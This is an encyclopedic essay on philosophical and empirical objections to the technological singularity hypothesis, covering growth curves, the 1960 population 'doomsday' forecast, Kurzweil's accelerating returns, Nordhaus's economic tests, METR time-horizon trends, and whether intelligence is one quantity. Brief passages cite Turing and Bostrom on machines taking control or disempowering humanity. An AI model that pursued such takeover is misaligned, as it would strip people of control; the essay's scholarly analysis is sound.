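# Philosophical objections to the technological singularity

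## What does the singularity hypothesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which self-improving machines quickly become far more intelligent than people, and after which human history no longer follows its earlier course. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a point is coming or, more generally, that some quantity, usually machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate until human history changes discontinuously. In the best-known version, the intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design still better ones, at increasing speed. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have defended versions of the hypothesis since the mid-twentieth century. Critics object that the defenders extrapolate growth curves too far, treat intelligence as one quantity, make claims that no evidence could refute, and base predictions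 on imagined cases.

### From Good to Bostrom

Most critics target a single paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later authors often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

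The rest of the monograph is mostly about how assemblies of neurons might store memory and meaning. Good offered little support for the jump from human level to far beyond it, apart from a guess that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The idea was not entirely new in 1965. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a paper Good wrote in 1959 and cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

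The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the hypothesis its name. Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs, but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge described the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded", so unpredictability is part of his idea. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

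Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based it on historical trends, chiefly the falling price of computation, which he attributed to a general "law of accelerating returns", and he predicted that the singularity would arrive in about 2045. He described it as a period in which people merge with their technology. Growth rates in this period would be enormous but finite, he held, so it would only appear to be a break in history.

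The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises, each of which an opponent can deny. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban stops intelligent beings from using their capacities. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a much slower timetable than Vinge's or Kurzweil's.

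In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, focused on how fast and how dangerous the change would be. He roughly defined superintelligence as a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. He thought it highly likely that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years, and he argued that the resulting agents might be able to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless.

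### A quantity, its acceleration, and a break

These writers do not all predict the same thing. To compare them, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three co-editors proposed a three-part definition in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which the philosopher David Thorstad adopted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). As Thorstad states it, a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden made superintelligence an explicit part of the definition, explaining that the earlier wording had assumed it.

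For Good, the quantity is intelligence. For Kurzweil, according to Eden's survey, it is the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson looks at the growth rate of the economy, and the physicist Eric Chaisson looks at energy rate density, the flow of energy through a system per unit of mass. People can measure the last three with some confidence, but much of the dispute is about whether anyone can measure intelligence.

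Accounts of the discontinuity vary just as much. Chalmers uses the mouse comparison as his threshold. Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, whom Thorstad quotes, require general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", rather than any one person. More recent usage can be looser, keeping the acceleration but more or less giving up the discontinuity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

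A sound objection to one version of the hypothesis may therefore leave others unaffected. If computer chips stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil would lose his main evidence and Vinge would lose much of his, since he based his dates largely on hardware trends. Good's paragraph doesn't rely on any trend, and Chalmers already considered hardware a poor guide because he thought the bottleneck was software. If intelligence is not a single measurable thing, Good's definition has a serious problem. A count of computations per dollar would be unaffected, though Kurzweil would still have to explain how cheap computation leads to a break in history. Critics may also reject only one part of the hypothesis. Eden reports, for example, that Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even expects superintelligence, and denies only that its arrival would matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

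The versions also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the intelligence explosion, sorted them in 2007 into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). Kurzweil extends his curves smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines. If Vinge is right, such a forecast is impossible, and if Good is right, the curve should bend sharply upward there. Eden points out a cruder confusion, between a singularity of artificial minds and one of enhanced humans. Writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation, and an argument about the dangers of one has little bearing on the other.

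### Three growth curves

"Accelerating growth" needs its own definition because three quite different curves can look alike at first. Let Q be the quantity, Q₀ its starting value, and t the time elapsed.

Under exponential growth,

Q(t) = Q₀ · 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time, which never changes. Q eventually passes any value one cares to name, but at every finite date it is finite.

Under hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form,

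Q(t) = Q₀ · T/(T − t).

The first doubling is complete at T/2, the second at 3T/4, and the third at 7T/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so Q grows without bound as t approaches the date T.

Under logistic growth,

Q(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is a ceiling, k sets the pace, and m is the date at which Q reaches half of L. Well before m the curve is almost exponential. Afterwards growth slows, and Q creeps up towards L without reaching it.

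Only the hyperbolic curve contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, at t = T. An argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion, and credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, shows how such a curve might arise. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings occur before the end of the fourth year, and the speeds at successive doublings exactly match the hyperbolic formula with T = 4. This process makes the machines faster but not more intelligent, and Chalmers treats the speed explosion as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. He also grants that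 infinite speed is physically impossible. With finite energy the process must stop somewhere, but he claims that it may stop far above the human level.

Many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, while 2^t has none anywhere. Walsh calls this point a quibble, and against most versions of the hypothesis it is one. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word "singularity". In the strict sense, the only one Walsh's point counts against, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the loose sense, fast technical change has unpredictable consequences. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion with or without an infinity.

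Thorstad draws a more damaging objection from the same distinction. Exponential growth adds more units each year, but its percentage rate is constant and can be very low. At 2 per cent a year, he calculates, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take twenty years, which is fast by historical standards but not much like an explosion. Thorstad says this is why most authors have proposed faster growth. The model in Bostrom's book, for example, is hyperbolic. In it, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months, a thousandfold gain takes just under eighteen, and at eighteen months the curve goes to infinity. A defender must therefore choose between a modest growth claim that may not produce the break and a very strong one that needs correspondingly strong support.

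Critics usually propose a logistic curve instead, but logistic growth does not by itself rule out the predicted break. If the ceiling L were far enough above human intelligence, machines could pass through the entire break before their growth levelled off. Critics therefore need a reason to think that growth will slow early. Thorstad insists that defenders need a reason to think it will stay fast across many orders of magnitude, and a steep curve is not a reason to believe either claim.

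### A movement and an academic debate

For a long time the hypothesis had more activists than academic readers. The transhumanist writer Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. It later came to mean someone who expects a singularity fairly soon and thinks people should act deliberately to make it turn out well. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity, but within months he began to doubt that great intelligence would bring benevolence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute held a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012 and later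 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited school on a NASA site in California that would teach leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to humanity's large problems. According to Thorstad, the hypothesis also influenced charity through the effective altruism movement, some of whose donors moved money from global health towards preventing disasters from AI.

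Chalmers complained in 2010 that philosophers and AI researchers had left the singularity to internet forums and popular books, and he guessed that its speculative flavour had put them off. His article grew out of an invitation to the 2009 Summit. At a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, where he also gave a talk on the singularity, he and Uziel Awret, who became the guest editor, agreed that the topic would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal published the article that year and received enough commentaries to fill two special issues in 2012. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the first issue describes contributors who included philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist and a cosmologist. Much of what they wrote was not about growth. Daniel Dennett discussed Chalmers's view of consciousness instead of the singularity, and several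 others asked whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Chalmers answered 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

*Singularity Hypotheses* grew out of sessions on the singularity that Eden and his colleagues ran at European conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010. They found that they could not assess the criticisms because nobody had made clear which claims the critics were attacking. They then solicited essays from both sides and printed a short rebuttal after each one.

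### Three kinds of critic

The critics who came out of these exchanges hold different views. Thorstad, one of them, sorts them by how much they concede.

Some critics accept almost none of the argument because they doubt the concept of general intelligence or its application to machines. Chalmers places Chris Nunn, Francis Heylighen and Jesse Prinz in this group. Nunn, a psychiatrist, holds that information depends on its context in a way that complicates any attempt to define intelligence better. If doubts like these are right, "AI+" and the premises that contain it have no clear meaning. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument relies on a concept of intelligence. He begins by assuming a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, and undertakes to show later how one might do without it.

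Others accept the concept but deny that machines will reach the human level, at least any time soon. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following rules over symbols. Chalmers replies that the hypothesis does not depend on any particular kind of machine. If brains work by some other process, engineers can try to build devices that use it. This reply has some force against Dreyfus, who allowed that the brain might be a non-symbolic mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units.

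Thorstad grants both points for the sake of argument and Walsh believes them, but both doubt the growth. In 2016 Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence in thirty or forty years, but he rejected the idea of runaway growth. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who wrote for the second special issue, suggested that such growth could fail because more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design intelligent machines. In Chalmers's scheme, this is an objection to the step from AI+ to AI++, while Lucas disputes the claim that there will be AI at all.

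The categories overlap a little. Heylighen, whom Thorstad lists among the doubters of the concept, also rejects Chalmers's argument that engineers could reproduce a brain, because he thinks a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. But the categories help show which evidence bears on which objection. A machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task would count heavily against Lucas's objection. It would count against Walsh's, which concerns what such a machine does next, only if there were also signs that the machine's own work was making each improvement come faster than the last.

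## Can past growth be extended to a singularity?

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to almost two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on the date in the paper's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Thorstad uses their forecast as a warning to anyone who expects machine intelligence to keep growing fast because it has grown fast so far. The forecast is a good test case because the population growth was real, the curve fitted the data closely, and anyone can now check the result.

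### The population hyperbola

The usual equation for population growth is dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate per person, births minus deaths. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let a rise with N, in proportion to N^(1/k), where k is a number they estimated from the data. The solution is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population, it became

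N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November. The estimate had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960, compared with 3.02 billion in the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*. For 2020 it gives 26.6 billion, compared with 7.89 billion in Statistics Times' *World population*, which follows the UN's figures. For 1 July 2026 it gives about 480 billion, compared with 8.30 billion in the UN-based series. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2024 projection has population peaking at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, and each of the UN's last two revisions lowered the figures.

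After 1960 the birth rate fell, from more than five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data. Its *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) shows that the growth rate peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1962 and 1963, within three years of the paper. The rate has since halved. Von Foerster and his colleagues had suggested that society hold population steady by cutting births to about half their 1960 level, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts the present birth rate slightly below half its 1960 level.

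The formula would have failed even if families had stayed large. It implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 per cent in 1960 and over 14 per cent in 2020. Even the highest national birth rates on record are little more than five births a year for every hundred people. For the formula to hold, the whole world would have had to match those rates by about 2007, with nobody dying. Better survival had raised the growth rate for centuries, but it could do so only up to a limit because a death rate cannot fall below zero.

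### Why the good fit gave no warning

The typical error of the fit was about 7 per cent, over a period that included several technological revolutions. By the paper's calculations, the forecast had also been converging. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This convergence is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all of these forecasts would have used data from a time when more people meant faster growth, and no amount of such data could show when that relation would end.

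"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents it as reassuring that its population forecast extends the evidence by only 4 per cent, measured in years. On the paper's own curve, population had doubled almost five times between the year 0 and 1958, and the forecast needed infinitely many more doublings. Most arguments for a singularity extend a trend in the same way. They cover few future years compared with the years of data, but they require the quantity to grow by much more than it ever has before.

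For a long time afterwards, checks supported the forecast. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby lists two that *Science* published, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that population was still above the forecast curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK reports that population fell below the curve around 1993, and that the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

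All these checks compared the total population with the curve, but the growth rate had already fallen below the rate the curve implied decades earlier. In 1990 the formula implied growth of 2.7 per cent, while the actual increase was about 1.8 per cent, or almost 93.7 million people according to Statistics Times. A total built up over centuries responds slowly when its growth rate falls, so a forecaster who watches only the total will notice the slowdown late.

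### Curves that look alike

Population growth changed course because its causes changed. It is also hard, for a purely mathematical reason, to predict from early data where a curve will end. An exponential that starts at 1 and grows at rate 1 equals e^t at time t. Two logistic curves can have the same start and the same initial rate, yet one can have a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000.

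| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 148 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 1,095 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 21,552 |

At time 3 the lower logistic curve is less than 2 per cent below the exponential, but by time 10 the exponential is 23 times as high. An observer at time 3 whose measurements are off by a few per cent cannot tell which of the three curves the data follow.

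A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by almost exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. At 2 per cent of the ceiling it is about 2 per cent low, and at 10 per cent it is about 10 per cent low. If the data scatter by 7 per cent, as von Foerster's did, the scatter hides the difference between the curves until the quantity reaches roughly 7 per cent of its ceiling. The quantity can then grow only another fourteenfold, which may be a great deal but is not the unlimited growth expected from the exponential.

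Fitting a more flexible formula does not help much. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests moving von Foerster's doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17, which also gives a reasonably good fit. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term for finite resources, like the one that turns exponential growth into logistic growth. The resulting model fits reasonably well and has no doomsday date.

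Someone who sees the value 20 at time 3 therefore cannot tell whether growth will continue to 22,026 or stop near 1,000. To support its prediction, each side needs to know something about what drives the growth.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains technological growth with his "law of accelerating returns", which he set out in a 2001 essay of that name and developed in *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that any evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next, so each generation of tools arrives sooner than the last. For example, engineers drew the first computers by hand, and later engineers designed chips on computers. In his view, technology also attracts more money and people as it becomes more useful, which speeds up growth further. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

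By his figures, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential, but the amount is still finite at every date.

Kurzweil has always accepted that particular technologies level off, but he replies that each exhausted S-curve is followed by another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum, and then transistors took over. He counts five such paradigms in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and a sixth paradigm, probably three-dimensional circuits, to replace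 it.

This is a serious answer to the simplest objection, that no exponential lasts for ever. If the successor always arrives in time, the limits of any one technology do not matter. But four successions within one industry are little evidence that it always will. In other industries the successor never came, or came and failed. Airliners in 2026 fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and Concorde, which flew faster, left service in 2003. Kurzweil can reply that his law covers information technologies, where the product helps to design its successor, which is not true of aircraft. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend mostly on this feedback and much less on the series of S-curves.

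The computing record is also less smooth than Kurzweil's account. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured the cost of standard calculations back to the days of manual arithmetic. He found an enormous overall gain, but progress was much slower before a major break around the Second World War. That pattern fits the arrival of one new technology better than a law that had been operating all along. The doubling time also did not keep shrinking after Kurzweil wrote. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the kind of chip on which most AI systems run. They found that the computation a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. Chips that use less precise arithmetic for AI have done better than this figure suggests,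 but a law of accelerating returns should not have produced a slower doubling at all.

### Modis and the choice of milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, criticized Kurzweil's curves in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He maintains that natural growth follows S-curves, and that what people call exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve whose ceiling they have not yet noticed. He thinks the same is true of a chain of successive S-curves, because the small curves add up to a larger S-curve. On this view, the transistor may have taken computing past the limits of the vacuum tube, but the whole sequence of technologies could still reach a limit.

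Modis had first-hand knowledge of one part of Kurzweil's evidence, a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. For each milestone, the chart plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up for billions of years. To show that he had not picked the events himself, he used fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

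Much of this material came from an article that Modis had published in 2002, and one of the fifteen lists was his own, compiled from the others, so the lists are not independent. A more basic problem is that somebody had to decide what counts as a milestone. Modis defined the change that a milestone brings as its importance divided by the time until the next one, then treated all milestones as equally important. Under these assumptions, change speeds up whenever the listed events are closer together. It would therefore appear to speed up even if the compilers had included a larger number of recent events simply because they knew more about them.

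Suppose that a historian remembers about equally many events from each tenfold stretch of the past, such as one from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Plotted on Kurzweil's axes, these points form a straight line, even though the example assumes nothing about the pace of events. A monk who remembered the past in the same way in 1200 would have drawn the same line, with history converging on his own lifetime. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher sympathetic to the singularity, similarly suggested in 2006 that the apparent acceleration may reflect how people allot memory to past events. Change may still have accelerated, since writing, printing and computers did come at shrinking intervals, but the straight line is not enough to show this because it would appear either way.

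Modis makes a strong case against Kurzweil's extrapolation but gives little reason to believe his own forecast, which has the same weakness. In the 2002 article he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change was already about as high as it would ever be. He relied on the same selected events as Kurzweil, and his fit had to estimate a ceiling the world had not reached.

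### The first-step fallacy

Modis disputes the shape of the curve, while Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), asked whether there was a curve at all. He took the name of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticized the optimism of AI researchers in the 1960s. Those researchers had early successes with simple problems and assumed that they had taken the first step on a path to human intelligence. According to Dreyfus, the idea of a first step already contains the idea of a successful last one. A person who climbs a hill gets higher but has no assurance of reaching the sky. His brother Stuart Dreyfus made the comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

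A measure can rise steadily, with no apparent limit, and still not show how close we are to the goal. For example, the number of computations a dollar buys can keep rising even if no one knows how to turn computation into thought.

Dreyfus went further and claimed that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all. Programs now write working software and prove new theorems, which is strong evidence that they have come closer to human abilities since 2012. Still, even very large steps may lead only partway, and predicting the rest requires some account of what the remaining steps involve. Dreyfus likewise could not infer from the failures of the 1960s that later methods would fail, and some of them succeeded.

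### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends mostly on how well machines can substitute for everything else in the economy. Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if a singularity were approaching, then looked for those signs.

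A standard production formula brings out the point. Let K stand for capital, including computers and software, let L stand for labour, and let output be

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and ρ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If ρ is above zero, ever cheaper machines can raise output without limit even if the number of workers stays the same, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital approaches 100 per cent. If ρ is below zero, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of L, however many machines there are. Workers then become the bottleneck, and most of the income goes to them. Something similar holds for consumers. If people respond to cheap computing by spending a growing share of their money on it, its rapid progress spreads through the whole economy. If they take the saving and spend it on housing and medical care, the slow industries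 hold back the average.

An approaching singularity should show up in economic data long before growth explodes. Nordhaus listed seven signs, including faster growth of productivity and wages, more capital for each unit of output, and a rising share of spending on information goods. Five of the seven were evidence against a coming singularity; productivity growth, for instance, was not accelerating. The other two, capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, were moving in the direction a singularity would require, but so slowly that it was still on the order of a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

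These tests improve on curve-fitting because they are based on rates and causes instead of totals. A demographer using similar tests in 1965 would have noticed that birth rates were starting to fall. But Nordhaus's data end before the present generation of AI systems, so they don't capture those systems' effects on the economy. The tests also give an early warning only if machines replace labour gradually. If machines replaced most research workers within a few years, the change would show up late in the national accounts. The negative result is therefore good evidence against an economic singularity already under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few laboratories.

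### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes the trend that arguments about rapid AI progress now rely on most. Its staff time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The unit is at least clear, which is less true of combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

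In METR's January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1*, an exponential fit to all the data since 2019 shows the time horizon doubling about every 197 days. Starting the fit in 2024 shortens the doubling time to 89 days.

Over two years, the slower trend gives 3.7 doublings, a factor of 13, and the faster one gives 8.2 doublings, a factor of almost 300. The table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. Two years of growth at the slower rate would bring the horizon to about 70 hours, less than two working weeks. At the faster rate it would be about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work. A system with the shorter horizon could take over a small assignment, while one with the longer horizon could take over a substantial research project. Errors in the starting value matter far less than the choice of trend. In March 2026 METR corrected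 its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Starting 20 per cent lower would delay the faster trend by about a month.

The shorter doubling time might also be a sign that growth is hyperbolic. In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the quantity becomes infinite, so a current doubling time of 89 days would put infinity 178 days away, in the summer of 2026. METR has not proposed this, and the calculation mainly shows how quickly such a formula reaches infinity. An infinite time horizon would be less absurd than an infinite population, however, because it would only mean that a system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, as a competent and patient person might. This is one reason some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. It also means that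 an infinite time horizon would not imply unlimited intelligence.

The next measurements were closer to the faster trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The 89-day trend gives a little over nine hours, and the 197-day trend about seven. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, METR could only put the horizon at 16 hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. METR can no longer tell reliably whether the strongest models are keeping to the faster trend, exceeding it or falling behind. If its figures now level off, that may be because the tests have reached their limit, even though the models are still improving.

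Even with better tests, the trend might not continue at the same rate. Companies have greatly increased spending on chips, data and researchers since 2019, and the time horizon reflects all of it. The trend may slow if the spending slows, or steepen if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves. In either case the past doubling time would be the wrong guide, for the same reason that population data from before 1960 were.

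### What the defenders can say

Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that, over the past fifteen years, extrapolating trends has usually worked better than predicting that they would slow down. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it solved about 50 per cent. Experts have been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades, mostly too early. For a generation, von Foerster's equation predicted world population better than many demographers did. Sceptics who say that every exponential ends don't tell us when, and someone who had bet every year that the end had come would have lost most of the bets.

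A ceiling far above the human level would not prevent the break, and physics allows a very high one. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, far more than any computer or brain. Evolution had to fit the human brain through a birth canal and run it on about twenty watts, and nothing suggests that it stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. The mathematics of the logistic curve also helps the defender a little, because a logistic trend that shows no bend must still be some way below its ceiling.

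I find no answer to this in Modis or Dreyfus.

Thorstad would answer that defenders still have to show that rapid growth will last, and that not knowing where the ceiling is does not show this. Trend-following has mostly succeeded in forecasts over a year or two, a handful of doublings ahead. That record is a good reason to take METR's faster trend seriously for 2027, but it is much weaker evidence for a thousandfold increase after that.

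A more ambitious defence starts from why von Foerster's curve failed. The SSC Podcast (2019) presents an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who credits most of the good ideas in it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this account, for most of history more people produced more inventions, and the inventions fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children, so that wealth no longer produced more inventors. AI could close the loop again, because money can buy more computers, and computers that do research would be inventors too. If that is right, the 1960 forecast failed because one link in the loop broke, which leaves open whether machines could restore it. They would also have to make discoveries fast enough to outweigh the falling productivity of research, and no curve fitted to past growth can show whether they would.

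## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Population, computations per dollar and METR's time horizon all have units. A graph of an intelligence explosion must plot intelligence itself, which requires a way to rank minds from lower to higher. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out that without such a ranking, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. Like several earlier critics, they deny that any non-arbitrary ranking exists.

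### Comparing lists of abilities

If intelligence is a list of abilities, one system is more intelligent than another without qualification only if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more, a relation mathematicians call dominance. If each system is better than the other at something, which is more intelligent depends on how much each ability counts, and somebody has to choose the weights. In this invented example, three systems have scores out of ten.

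| System | Proving theorems | Reading a cluttered scene | Running a long project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 7 |

If all three abilities count equally, B leads A with an average of 6.3 to 6.0. If theorems count for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A leads by 6.75 to 6.0. When the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, A leads once theorems count for more than about 38 per cent. System C dominates both A and B, so it comes first under any positive weights. Only dominance guarantees this, because if A is worse than B at even one ability, giving that ability almost all the weight puts B ahead.

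Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The machine surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, so nobody has to add up its abilities. But this comparison shows only which of two systems is ahead. To claim that intelligence accelerates, a defender of the singularity needs a number that rises from one machine to the next.

Strict dominance is also a very demanding test. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, so by this test no human is more intelligent than a squirrel. Most people would rightly disagree, because a person comes out ahead under almost any weights that someone would seriously defend. Many other comparisons also depend on the weights in principle, but the choice makes no difference in practice.

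### Pinker's many intelligences

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the objection in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. He inferred that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and he expected better and better gadgets but no omnipotent superintelligence.

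Pinker added that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. In fact the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had done so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They gave a system π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own rewards. V is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones.

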